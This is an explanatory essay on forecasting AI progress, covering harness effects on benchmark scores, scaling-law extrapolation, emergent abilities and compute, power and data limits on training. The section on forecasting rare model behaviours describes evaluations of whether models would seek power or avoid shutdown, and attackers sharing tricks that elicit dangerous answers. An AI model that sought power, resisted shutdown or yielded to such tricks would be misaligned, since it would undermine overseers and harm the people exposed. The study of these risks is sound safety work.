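A *harness* is the software that connects an AI model to a test and controls what information the model keeps between steps. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows how much the harness can affect a model's score. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter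 harness, which keeps the model's hidden reasoning between steps and condenses long conversations.

Astra used its maximum reasoning setting for the first score and a lower one for the second. At the maximum setting, it scored 98.6% in the Provider Adapter, so the harness accounts for the difference. With reasoning off, it scored 96.7% there, well above its best result in the Standard harness.

News reports made scores from the two set-ups look like a single leap by comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains this, though TNW had made the same comparison in its own coverage. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported in July that keeping earlier reasoning and condensing conversations tripled Sol's scores without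 changing the model.

The improvement is still large on the Standard harness alone, from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra. ARC Prize now reports both scores with labels. The higher score better reflects what a customer can get from the model with its developer's own tools, but a forecaster who adds it to a series of Standard scores will count the effect of changing the harness as improvement in the models.

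Whether the model or the harness contributed more depends on the unit. Changing the model added 55 percentage points, and changing the harness, at maximum reasoning, added 36. In log-odds, the scale on which METR and Epoch AI fit their curves, changing the model added 3.0 and changing the harness added 3.7.

### Does capability have a unit?

Gregory Lewis, whom Nguyen and Fithian cite among the critics of METR's chart, argues that no scale of AI capability has a natural unit. One degree Celsius is the same amount of warming at any temperature, but nobody has established an equivalent unit for capability. Test scores can therefore show that one model is better than another, but not by how much.

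Lewis illustrates this with two of Anthropic's models, Opus 4.5, which has a horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6, which has a horizon of 719 minutes. If capability is measured in minutes of horizon, this upgrade was a bigger advance than all the progress from the beginning of computing up to Opus 4.5. If it is measured in doublings, the upgrade was worth 1.3 doublings, a small part of the total. METR's data fit both descriptions. He also finds that the share of tasks solved rises nearly linearly with the logarithm of the horizon, and that each doubling corresponds to an additional 6 percentage points, or about 14 tasks.

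The choice of unit alone can't explain why the ECI and METR's horizons both bend in 2024, since both were fairly straight before then on their usual scales. Lewis suggests the two may share an artefact. METR joined a set of very short, single-step tasks to a set of longer ones, and he argues that the longer ones *discriminate* more sharply, meaning that a small difference in ability changes the results more.

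Suppose a model gets each step of a task right 90% of the time and its successor 95%. On a single step, the odds of success rise by a factor of 2.1. On a task that needs 20 correct steps in a row, success rises from 12% to 36%, and the odds rise by a factor of 4. If one curve covers both kinds of task, steady improvement in single steps can appear to speed up once models reach the longer tasks.

Something similar may have affected the ECI. Many new benchmarks for mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning appeared from 2024, just as developers began training models for that kind of work. Lewis estimates that these benchmarks discriminate about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. The WeirdML benchmark discriminates less sharply and showed no acceleration in Epoch AI's comparison, as we would expect if his explanation is right.

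Lewis's argument is a good reason not to count the ECI and METR's horizons as two independent confirmations of a break, but it doesn't show that the break is an artefact. Epoch AI's method estimates how sharply each benchmark separates stronger systems from weaker ones and adjusts for it, although the adjustment assumes that all benchmarks follow the same S-shaped curve. METR's curve includes no such adjustment for individual tasks, so the objection is more serious there. But the boundary between METR's short and long tasks lies well below one hour, so it can't explain the growth since early 2025, and neither can the flat stretch. Lewis describes his own evidence as far from conclusive.

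An index with arbitrary units can still be useful if it predicts something people care about. IQ points have no natural size, yet IQ helps to predict school results and job performance, as Lewis accepts. For AI, the outcome could be how often agents finish real research tasks, or how much customers pay for a better model. A forecaster can then use the index without deciding what capability is, but has to keep checking whether the relationship holds as the index reaches new levels. Naam's comparison with OpenAI's internal work is one such check.

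### Telling a real break from an artefact

The most direct test is to rerun old and new models on the same tasks, with the same harness, testing software and rule for handling cheating. According to METR, horizons on identical tasks grew 31-fold from GPT-4o to Opus 4.5 with its old software and 45-fold with the replacement. The individual estimates are too noisy to attribute that whole difference to the software. If a bend disappears in a uniform rerun, it came from the change of test, but if it remains, it could still come from the tasks themselves. A complete rerun is no longer possible because developers have withdrawn some of the oldest models.

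Forecasters can also follow success on tasks of one fixed length. Nguyen and Fithian plot the estimated log-odds of success against model release date, with one line per task length, from 15 seconds to 16 hours. If the conversion from difficulty to minutes caused the bend, these lines should stay straight while the horizon bends. If models began to improve faster, the lines for several task lengths should steepen at about the same date. The comparison works best with raw success rates, because a fitted statistical model that gives every task the same slope forces the lines to move together.

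Developers that trail the leaders offer another test. An artefact at one place on the scale should bend each developer's trend when its models reach that place, even a year or two after the leaders, whereas a new training method should bend the trend when the developer adopts it, whatever level its models have reached. Both can happen at once if the new method carries a trailing developer's models past that place on the scale. Small reasoning models that still score low on the scale would therefore be the most informative cases. The scale can't be responsible if they improve faster than earlier models did over the same range of tasks.

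## Do results from small AI experiments hold at larger scale?

AI developers cannot afford to test every idea on their largest models, so they train small ones and extrapolate. Training compute rises over time, so the next large run falls outside the range of earlier runs. But unlike hydrologists, developers can set the driver, in this case compute, to any level they can afford. They can fit a curve to small runs, then train a larger model to check the forecast.

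### Straight lines on logarithmic axes

In *pretraining*, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text. Its *loss* is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next. Lower loss means better predictions. Researchers have repeatedly found that loss *L* falls as a power of compute *C*, a relation they call a *scaling law*:

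*L* = ε + *kC*^(−α), or equivalently log(*L* − ε) = log *k* − α log *C*.

Here ε is the irreducible loss, which no amount of compute can remove because text is not perfectly predictable. The second form is a straight line on logarithmic axes. If α is 0.05, ten times as much compute removes about 11% of the loss above ε, and halving that loss takes about a million times as much. An analyst who plots *L* without subtracting ε will see the line flatten, even though the same law holds throughout.

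Developers can spend compute on a larger model or on more training data. For a model with *N* parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and *D* pieces of text, the most widely used formula has the form

*L* = ε + *u*/*N*^μ + *v*/*D*^ν.

Compute *C* is proportional to *N* × *D*. For a fixed compute budget, the loss is lowest when *N* grows as *C*^(ν/(μ+ν)) and *D* as *C*^(μ/(μ+ν)). If μ and ν are equal, model size and data should grow at the same rate.

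### Why the first estimates were wrong

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and co-authors estimated that, as training compute *C* increases, the best model size grows as *C*^0.73 and the best amount of data as *C*^0.27. Jordan Hoffmann and co-authors revised both exponents to about 0.5 in 2022. With ten thousand times as much compute, the best model would be about 830 times as large and use 12 times as much data under the first estimate. Under the second, both would increase 100 times. Developers who followed the earlier estimate trained their models, including GPT-3, on too little text.

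Lourie, Cho and colleagues recount in *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) how later researchers traced the disagreement to differences in method. The two groups differed in whether they counted the parameters that convert text into numbers, how gradually they raised the learning rate at the start of training, and how they adjusted training settings for each model size. These choices affect small models most, so they change the slope of the fitted line. The revision therefore corrected that slope and gave no evidence of a new regime at larger scale.

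Lourie and colleagues fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters, then tested the laws on models of 268 million to find out which choices matter. How they counted parameters made little difference. The search for good *hyperparameters*, the settings a developer chooses before training, mattered most. They could see no scaling law when they tried 4 combinations of settings per model size. With 64, the law was visible but extrapolated poorly, and with 256 it accurately predicted the larger models' performance.

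Small models need a longer search because fewer settings work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. An experimenter who tries four random settings therefore has about a 72% chance of missing that range with the small model and a 27% chance with the large one. This makes small models look worse than they should, so the improvement with scale looks steeper than it is.

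Even a well-tuned law becomes unreliable far from the data, because small runs barely constrain ε. Consider two invented curves:

- *L* = 1 + 2*C*^(−0.1)
- *L* = 1.5 + 1.5*C*^(−0.147)

Between *C* = 1 and *C* = 100 they never differ by more than about 0.02, but at *C* = 1,000,000 they differ by 0.19. Lourie and colleagues ran into this problem when comparing two positions for the normalisation layers, which keep numbers inside a model within a workable range. One design was better at every size they trained. The fitted laws predicted that the other would eventually overtake it if each design had its own ε, but not if both shared one ε. They preferred the design that did better at the sizes they trained, partly because it was also easier to tune.

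### Power laws that bend

Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula that allows the slope to change:

*y* = *a* + *bx*^(−*c*₀) · ∏ᵢ (1 + (*x*/*d*ᵢ)^(1/*f*ᵢ))^(−*c*ᵢ*f*ᵢ).

Here *y* is a measure of performance, such as the error rate, and *x* is whatever the experimenter scales up. The curve approaches the limit *a*, and *b* sets its height. The symbol ∏ denotes a product with one factor for each break. Break *i* occurs at *x* = *d*ᵢ, changes the slope by *c*ᵢ and is sharper when *f*ᵢ is smaller. With no breaks, the formula reduces to an ordinary power law.

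For a single break, the factor is close to 1 when *x* is far below *d*, so the slope of log(*y* − *a*) against log *x* is −*c*₀. When *x* is far above *d*, the factor is close to (*x*/*d*)^(−*c*₁), and the slope becomes −(*c*₀ + *c*₁). How early the change becomes visible depends on *f*. The table shows how far *y* − *a* falls below the original power law when *c*₁ = 1.

| Scale | Smooth break, *f* = 1 | *f* = 0.25 | Sharp break, *f* = 0.05 |
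|---|---|---|---|
| *d*/10 | 9% | 0.0025% | Practically zero |
| *d*/2 | 33% | 1.5% | 0.000005% |
| *d* | 50% | 16% | 3% |
| 10*d* | 91% | 90% | 90% |

All three curves end in nearly the same place. An experimenter whose measurements scatter by 1% could detect the smooth break at a tenth of the distance to it, but she couldn't detect the sharp one until she had almost reached it.

On a benchmark of scaling data, the formula extrapolated better than four others on 69% of image-classification tasks and 75% of language tasks. The next best formula came first on 14% and 10%. However, the points used for fitting usually extended into the region around a break. The tests therefore show that the formula can predict the slope after a break that has begun, which is easier than predicting a break from data that still follow a straight line.

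Caballero and colleagues examined that harder problem with a small model that learned to add four-digit numbers. Its performance began to improve much faster at about 415 training examples. They averaged more than 1,000 training runs at each data size, but their extrapolations were accurate only if the fit included runs with at least 720 examples. Even in a simulation without noise, they needed data up to about 415 examples. They concluded that nobody has a way to extrapolate past a sufficiently sharp break that lies well beyond the data.

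### Sudden gains in ability

In 2022 Jason Wei and co-authors called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On some tasks, successively larger models performed no better than chance until one did much better. If abilities appear this way, a developer could train a model with a dangerous skill after seeing no sign of it in smaller models.

Rylan Schaeffer and co-authors replied in 2023 that the way researchers score a task can create the jump. Suppose a model must produce a ten-digit answer and gets each digit right with probability *q*, independently of the others. Its chance of getting the whole answer right is *q*¹⁰.

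| Digits correct | Whole answers correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

A test of 100 questions that counts only fully correct answers would probably record no successes for the first model, although its successors get steadily more digits right. Forecasters can use the per-digit score to track this progress before any complete answer is correct. The jump in complete answers still matters, because a person who needs a correct sum gets little from seven correct digits out of ten.

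Changing the metric doesn't smooth out every jump. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) cites later work in which some abilities still appeared abruptly. The addition model also provides some evidence that the choice of metric isn't the whole explanation. Caballero and colleagues fitted its test loss over the course of training with a curve that has two breaks, even though loss gives credit for partial progress.

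Zhengxiao Du and co-authors proposed in 2024 that pretraining loss is the relevant driver of performance. They found that on certain tasks, models of any size stayed at chance until their loss fell below a particular level, then improved. This happened even with scores that give partial credit. The threshold can be hard to see from model size alone, because a small model trained on a lot of text can reach the same loss as a larger one trained on less.

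If an ability appears once loss falls below a threshold, forecasters can use a scaling law to estimate how much compute a model needs to reach it. But they first need to find the threshold, which requires testing a model that has already crossed it. An experimenter might do this cheaply by training a small model for unusually long, if it can reach that loss. She also needs to keep the training data the same, because equal loss on different data does not reliably mean equal ability.

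### How often task scores follow a predictable curve

Forecasts of AI abilities usually predict loss from compute, then task scores from loss. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that a common version of the second step assumes that average loss contains all the information needed to predict every task score, and that each score follows an S-shaped curve as loss falls.

Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling, and found that scores followed a smooth, predictable trend on 18 of them (39%). On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, changed direction, jumped suddenly, scattered widely or showed no trend.

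The 39% depends on the experimental setting. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores rose and fell in one set of experiments but followed a clean curve in another, which differed in its answer choices and other details. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend when the models covered only a narrow range of losses, but one appeared over a wider range, so a short record can hide a real trend as well as a break. Changing the text used to measure loss could also reverse which of two training datasets looked better.

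A close fit to the observed part of a curve is also a poor guide to how accurate a forecast will be beyond it. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) used results from the first 80,000 training steps to predict accuracy at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as far. On HellaSwag, where a model chooses the most plausible continuation of a text, every method explained more than 90% of the variation within the observed range. But the forecast based on loss overshot, with a typical error of 9 percentage points, while one based on a measure tailored to the task was off by 0.3 points.

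Training compute predicted BoolQ results slightly better than the tailored measure did, and ordinary loss was a better predictor for a test of social reasoning. The experiment also lengthened training but did not increase model size, so we cannot tell from it whether the tailored measure would stay accurate for a much larger model.

### Curves for reinforcement learning

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, looked for a scaling law for reinforcement learning. For a fixed model and training dataset, they fitted

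*R*(*C*) = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀)/(1 + (*C*_mid/*C*)^*B*),

where *R* is the share of attempts that succeed, *R*₀ its starting value and *A* its ceiling. The model has made half its possible gain at *C*_mid, and *B* controls how quickly it makes the rest. With *B* = 2, close to the value for their best method, the model has made 80% of the gain at twice *C*_mid and 94% at four times.

The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of training for a model with 8 billion parameters, then used it to forecast results up to 100,000. (A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one AI chip.) For a larger model, they fitted the first 16,000 hours and forecast up to 45,000. Both forecasts closely matched the later results. Three runs of the method gave ceilings that varied by about 0.02, so differences of that size between methods could be noise.

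This is good evidence that a stable run continues on its curve, but the forecasts extended the curve by factors of only 2 and 2.8. By comparison, reinforcement-learning compute grew more than tenfold between OpenAI's o1 and o3 models, according to Khatri and colleagues. They also tested the forecasts on problems held out from the training set, which resemble the training problems more closely than most real work does. In some runs with small batches of problems, scores on these problems kept rising after progress on other tests had stalled.

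The ceiling depends on the training method. In one comparison, using more precise numbers in the model's final layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Longer answers and larger batches slowed early progress but led to higher ceilings, so a developer who judged methods only by short runs might pick the wrong one. Because developers can change the method, a levelling-off in a single run is weak evidence for the industry-wide levelling-off that Ge and colleagues' S-curves would imply.

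An S-curve is also hard to tell from a line that rises steadily with the logarithm of compute. If *B* = 2 in the curve above, a line through its midpoint with the same slope there differs from it by about 1% of the total possible gain at 1.5 times *C*_mid. At four times *C*_mid, the difference is 25% and the line has passed the ceiling. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, derived both shapes as local approximations to the same training process. They compared forecasts with results from later in training and found that the forecasts' reliability varied with the mixture of training problems and the subject of the test.

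*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) proposes one law for pretraining and reinforcement learning together, fitted to models of 20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters. To test it, the researchers removed each size in turn and predicted its results from the other three. Only the test on the largest size measures upward extrapolation, and that model is just 3.4 times the size of the next largest. The researchers treat the error on that test as a minimum for their forecasts at 1 and 2 billion parameters. They also report low errors for two new sizes, 32 and 410 million, but both lie inside the fitted range.

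### A second kind of scale

Even if a model never changes, using it more can produce results that a small test didn't show. If a model solves a problem only some of the time, its chance of solving it at least once grows with the number of independent attempts, just as a longer record is more likely to contain a rare flood. Suppose one model has a 10% chance of solving any problem on each attempt, while another always solves 30% of the problems and never solves the rest. With one attempt per problem, the second model solves three times as many on average. With 100 attempts per problem, the first solves nearly all of them, while the second still solves 30%.

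Cheng and colleagues often found, especially in mathematics, that reinforcement learning raised the share of problems models solved at the first attempt but lowered the share they solved within 1,024 attempts. On a planning task called BoxNet, however, training improved one model on both measures, from 3.8% to 9.9% at the first attempt and from 34% to 51% within 1,024. The researchers therefore could not infer from first-attempt results whether success within 1,024 attempts would rise or fall.

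Small tests can miss rare harmful behaviour that appears at larger scale. If a model gives a dangerous answer to one query in a million, a developer who tests it on 1,000 queries will probably see none. At a billion queries a day, the model would give about 1,000 such answers.

#### Fitting the tail

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict such failures from a small test. A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so each query has an *elicitation probability*, *p*, the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. A query can have a measurable *p* of 0.001 even if it has never produced that behaviour in testing. For many tests, the researchers calculated *p* directly from the probabilities the model assigned to a particular harmful output.

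They converted each *p* to a score,

ψ = −log(−log *p*),

and ranked the queries. Much as hydrologists assign a return period to each flood, this ranking gives the score that one query in *n* exceeds. To the ten highest scores they fitted the line

log(1/*n*) = *a*ψ + *b*,

and extended it to larger *n*. On this line, −log *p* for the worst query falls as a power of *n*. If the worst of 100 queries has a *p* of 0.0001 and the worst of 1,000 has 0.01, then −log *p* has halved. The forecast for 10,000 queries is 0.1, and for 100,000 it is about 0.32.

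The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which also supplies the GEV distribution for floods. The largest of many independent values tends towards one of three types of distribution, under fairly general conditions. For one of them, the Gumbel, the chance of exceeding a high value *x* is

1 − exp(−e^(−(*x* − *m*)/*s*)) ≈ e^(−(*x* − *m*)/*s*),

where *m* and *s* set its location and spread. The logarithm of the right-hand side is a straight line in *x*. The choice of the Gumbel is an assumption, which Jones and colleagues motivate partly by analogy with scaling laws for pretraining. With either of the other types, the tail would generally curve.

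#### How accurate the forecasts were

The researchers generated up to 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest *p* among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They compared their method with a simpler one that fits a bell-shaped curve to all the scores.

| Measure | Tail fit | Bell-shaped curve |
|---|---|---|
| Average error for the worst query | 1.7 powers of ten | 2.4 powers of ten |
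| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Average error for how often *p* exceeds a set level | 0.8 powers of ten | 3.7 powers of ten |

The tail fit was clearly better, but its forecasts were still off by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. The researchers also report that 72% of forecasts for the worst query fell within a factor of ten of the truth, so some of the others must have missed by several powers of ten. With larger samples of 1,000 queries, the average error fell to between 1.2 and 1.5 powers of ten, and it did not clearly grow as the forecast moved from 10,000 queries to 90,000.

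In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled complete answers and checked them for useful instructions. They correctly forecast whether any query would succeed in more than half of its attempts 75% of the time. They also tested multiple-choice questions on whether a model would seek power or avoid being shut down. Their method's average error in *p* was 0.05 on these questions, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. But its error rose to 0.14 on questions where no misaligned choice had yet reached a probability of 0.5, which are the cases where a developer most needs a forecast.

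#### One tail or several

The longest forecasts covered about three powers of ten, while going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones would cover six. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work over that range because the extra distance looks modest on logarithmic axes. They acknowledge that a test set may be too small to capture the extreme tail, and they assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution.

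The forecast also depends on the ten highest scores having the same cause as the worst failures at much larger scale. Suppose that most queries work by ordinary persuasion, but one in 100,000 contains an unusual trick that nearly always succeeds. A sample of 1,000 queries has a 1% chance of including the trick, so its ten highest scores would almost always come from persuasion. A deployment with a million queries would include the trick about ten times. The tail would therefore turn upward, as a flood curve does once the soil is saturated. Extreme value theory does not rule this out, because its result holds for very large samples, and 1,000 queries may not be enough.

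Attackers learn which queries work and share them, so a trick used in one of every 100,000 queries during testing can become common within days. More testing would eventually reveal the trick if people's queries stayed the same, but when the mix of queries shifts like this, the shift matters more than the number of queries.

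## Which thresholds could bend the trend in training compute?

A scaling law predicts what a developer gets from more training compute, but not how much compute developers will be able to use. Forecasters usually extrapolate the amount from past growth, and the best-known early trend failed badly. In 2018, OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, better known as "AI and Compute", reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing 300,000-fold in total.

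AlexNet, the image classifier at the start of the series, took about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Multiplying by 300,000 gives 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP for AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing system that DeepMind published in October 2017. GPT-4 came out 65 months later, so the trend predicted

1.5 × 10²³ × 2^(65/3.4) ≈ 8.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

The usual estimate for GPT-4 is 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 4,000 times less. OpenAI aimed for accuracy within a factor of 2 or 3, so an error in the starting figure can't explain the gap. Compute doubled only about seven times in those 65 months, or once every nine months.

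AlphaGo Zero was a poor starting point, because DeepMind had used far more compute on it than was typical even for large projects. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* leaves it out and still finds that growth slowed, to 4.2 times a year after about 2018. An analyst who used that slower rate but started from AlphaGo Zero would have overestimated GPT-4's training compute by a factor of about 18. The remaining factor of roughly 240 comes from the growth rate. The 80% interval for the date of the break runs from October 2016 to August 2019, and Epoch AI warns that neither the date nor the rates are robust. When OpenAI published in May 2018, the break was either too recent to show in the data or had not yet happened.

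Growth in training compute had clearly slowed by 2021. The forum post *AI and compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* reports that the compute used in the largest training run went through about ten doublings between 2015 and 2018, but less than one between 2018 and 2021. Staying on the trend would have required a run about 100 times as large as GPT-3's. The post estimates that GPT-3's run cost $5 million to $12 million, so one 100 times as large would have cost roughly $0.5 billion to $1.2 billion.

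The fast growth had come mainly from spending more to use more chips at once. AlexNet ran on two gaming chips, and large projects in 2014–16 used 10 to 100. Moving from a handful of chips to thousands greatly increases compute, but developers can't keep repeating that gain at the same speed. In 2018 the hardware for the largest runs cost a few million dollars. If it cost $5 million and chips improved by 40% a year in performance per dollar, doubling compute every 3.4 months would have required almost $190 billion of hardware for a single run by 2023. OpenAI had written that cost would eventually limit the trend, though it thought absolute limits were far away. Within two months, Carey (2018) warned in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that such growth would quickly become unaffordable.

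### The current trend and what it counts

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on 5 November, estimates that training compute has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. In July 2026, Epoch AI gave a 90% interval of 4 to 6 for the yearly growth factor. Each year, developers spend about 3.5 times as much on training as the year before, and each dollar buys about 49% more chip performance, which together give roughly the estimated growth. As of July 2026, the largest training run with a public estimate was Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

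If training compute grows fivefold a year, the largest run in November 2026 should be about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Outsiders can't check this, because developers of closed models rarely publish the necessary figures, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) acknowledges that it has little data on these models after early 2025. The most recent part of the trend is therefore already an extrapolation.

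The largest runs also don't always produce the best models. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than 3 times its training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). That is growth of at most about 1.5 times a year, while progress in measured capability sped up. GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, the model before it. Earlier GPT models had each been about 100 times larger than the last, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining to continue the pattern.

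Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for *post-training*, the later stage that includes reinforcement learning. New methods for reasoning models then made post-training much more productive. Epoch AI roughly estimates that a developer using them could cut pretraining tenfold, for example from $200 million to $20 million, and get the same performance while still spending $2 million on post-training. Applying the methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more experiments, data and time than OpenAI had with competitors close behind, so it applied them to a smaller model.

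With this shift, growth in post-training compute barely shows in the total at first, but later becomes impossible to sustain. Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute is growing tenfold every four months. In the invented example below, pretraining compute stays at 100 units and reinforcement learning compute grows at that pace.

| Month | Pretraining | Reinforcement learning | Total | Increase in total |
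|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 101 | |
| 4 | 100 | 10 | 110 | 9% |
| 8 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 82% |
| 12 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,100 | 450% |

In the first four months, a tenfold increase in the most productive kind of training barely changes total training compute. By month 12, another tenfold increase would require nearly ten times the whole budget. In September 2025, Epoch AI expected post-training to reach this point within little more than a year, after which its growth would have to slow.

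The training compute series also leaves out much of the compute developers use for research, because it counts only final training runs. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that most of the compute OpenAI used in 2024 went to experiments. The series doesn't count inference either. If models use more compute to answer customers, capability can rise without larger training runs. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, points out that developers can also use inference during training, for example to produce material for the next model. It is then unclear which model's total should include that compute.

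### Data movement between chips

During training, thousands of chips share each calculation and exchange partial results. Suppose each chip multiplies a block of numbers *d* units wide in all three dimensions. The chip's arithmetic grows as *d*³, but the data it exchanges grows only as *d*². With eight times as many chips on the same problem, each block is half as wide, and each operation requires twice as much communication. Beyond some number of chips, they spend much of their time waiting for data.

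Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, simulated different ways of dividing a three-month training run among chips and picked the fastest. They estimated that, with the hardware of the time, efficiency starts to fall at about 10²⁸ FLOP, or 20 times Grok 4's compute. If training compute grows 5 times a year, it will reach that level 1.9 years after Grok 4, around May 2027. Developers can go further by buying more chips, but each additional chip contributes less.

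A second limit comes from *latency*, the minimum time for an operation however little data it involves. A model processes its training data in batches, one after another, and each batch passes through the model's layers in order. In the simplified model that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph used, a batch needs 4*L* successive multiplications, where *L* is the number of blocks of layers. If each takes at least *t*_L, a run with *D* pieces of text and batches of size *b* lasts at least

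*t*_train = 4*L* · *t*_L · *D*/*b*.

They set *D* to 20 times the number of parameters *N*, and total compute is about 6*ND*. The largest possible run is then

*C*_max = 120 · (*b* · *t*_train/(80*L* · *t*_L))².

With batches of 4 million pieces of text, 100 blocks, three months of training and a latency of 9 microseconds, the limit is about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. The trend reaches that level in early 2032. Adding chips doesn't raise the limit, but it depends on the square of the other quantities, so doubling the batch size or the training time would raise it fourfold.

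The table gives the levels at which efficiency falls below 80% of what a single chip achieves, for models that use all their parameters on every piece of text. The dates assume fivefold annual growth from Grok 4.

| Assumption | Level | Date on trend |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 chips, standard network | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP | Late 2027 |
| Latency ten times lower | 1 × 10²⁹ FLOP | Late 2028 |
| All chips linked as fast as those in one server | 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP | Second half of 2029 |
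| Both improvements | 5 × 10³¹ FLOP | Late 2032 |
| Standard hardware, much larger batches | 3 × 10³³ FLOP | 2035 |

Better chips do not necessarily raise the limit. In the simulations, it was slightly lower for the H100 than for the older A100, because Nvidia had increased arithmetic speed more than connection speed. The largest uncertainty is how much batch size can grow with model size before larger batches stop making training more efficient. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider the last row optimistic, and note that researchers had paid this question little attention. The first and last rows differ by more than seven years of growth in training compute, so it is reasonable to expect higher costs at 10²⁸ FLOP but not to predict that growth will stop there.

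### Power, chips and training time

Large training runs need a lot of electricity, and building a site with a gigawatt of power takes about two years. The largest known site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has close to a gigawatt of power and the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at ordinary training precision. If training uses a third of that, a common assumption, the site can complete about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in three months, which matches the trend for November 2026.

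Meta's planned Hyperion site should reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. The trend in training compute for that month is 2.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which would take Hyperion about nine months of training. Developers may not want runs much longer than that, because a run that starts later can use better chips and methods. Epoch AI estimates that waiting becomes the better choice for runs longer than about nine months, and expects leading developers to reach this limit around 2027, with a 90% interval of 2025 to 2029. Runs have been getting 1.4 times longer every year. If they stopped getting longer, growth in training compute would fall from 5 times a year to about 3.6 times.

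To keep increasing training compute fivefold each year with runs of fixed length, developers would need about 3.75 times as much power each year. This assumes that computing per watt keeps improving by a third annually, as it did at OpenAI in 2024 and 2025. A one-gigawatt run in late 2026 would have to be followed by a 14-gigawatt run in late 2028. OpenAI's data centres had 1.9 gigawatts in total at the end of 2025, and the company forecasts a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts for 2027 across all its sites and uses. A single 14-gigawatt run in 2028 therefore looks unlikely.

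Developers can get around a shortage of power at one site by training across several, though this makes data movement harder. OpenAI did this for GPT-4.5, according to its chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, who is quoted in *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on the model. For the next tenfold increase, he named fault tolerance, the ability to keep training when parts of the system fail.

More sites do not help if there are too few chips to fill them. The combined computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from about 6 times in 2023. A memory shortage would also slow this growth, because AI chips can't ship without memory. Training compute has grown faster than chip supply partly because runs became longer. Epoch AI's earlier *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* found that the hardware behind the largest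 runs grew 2.4 times a year, while the world's stock of Nvidia chips grew 2.3 times. If runs stop getting longer, training compute can stay on trend only if the hardware behind them grows faster than chip supply and so takes a larger share of it.

OpenAI and Anthropic together had perhaps 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI supposes that they quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples. Starting from 20%, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% in five. The five developers with the most compute together had just under half of the total, and if all five grew at that pace, they would have all of it by about mid-2028. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as chip production allowed.

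Chip production can increase in response to the shortage. Broadcom's shipments of Google's AI chips doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. That is more than all the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025. So far, the shortage has led to higher prices. By May 2026, the cost of renting a chip had risen about 30% since the start of the year, which discourages some uses but doesn't stop the largest training runs.

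### Training data

Developers may run out of human-written text. If a model with *N* parameters needs *r* tokens (pieces of text) per parameter, it trains on *D* = *rN* tokens and uses 6*D*²/*r* FLOP of compute, so the amount of text grows with the square root of compute. The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* suggests that *r* could be as high as 240 for models that use only a small part of their parameters on each token. At that ratio, a run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP would need about 400 trillion tokens. Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, held an estimated 240 trillion tokens before filtering.

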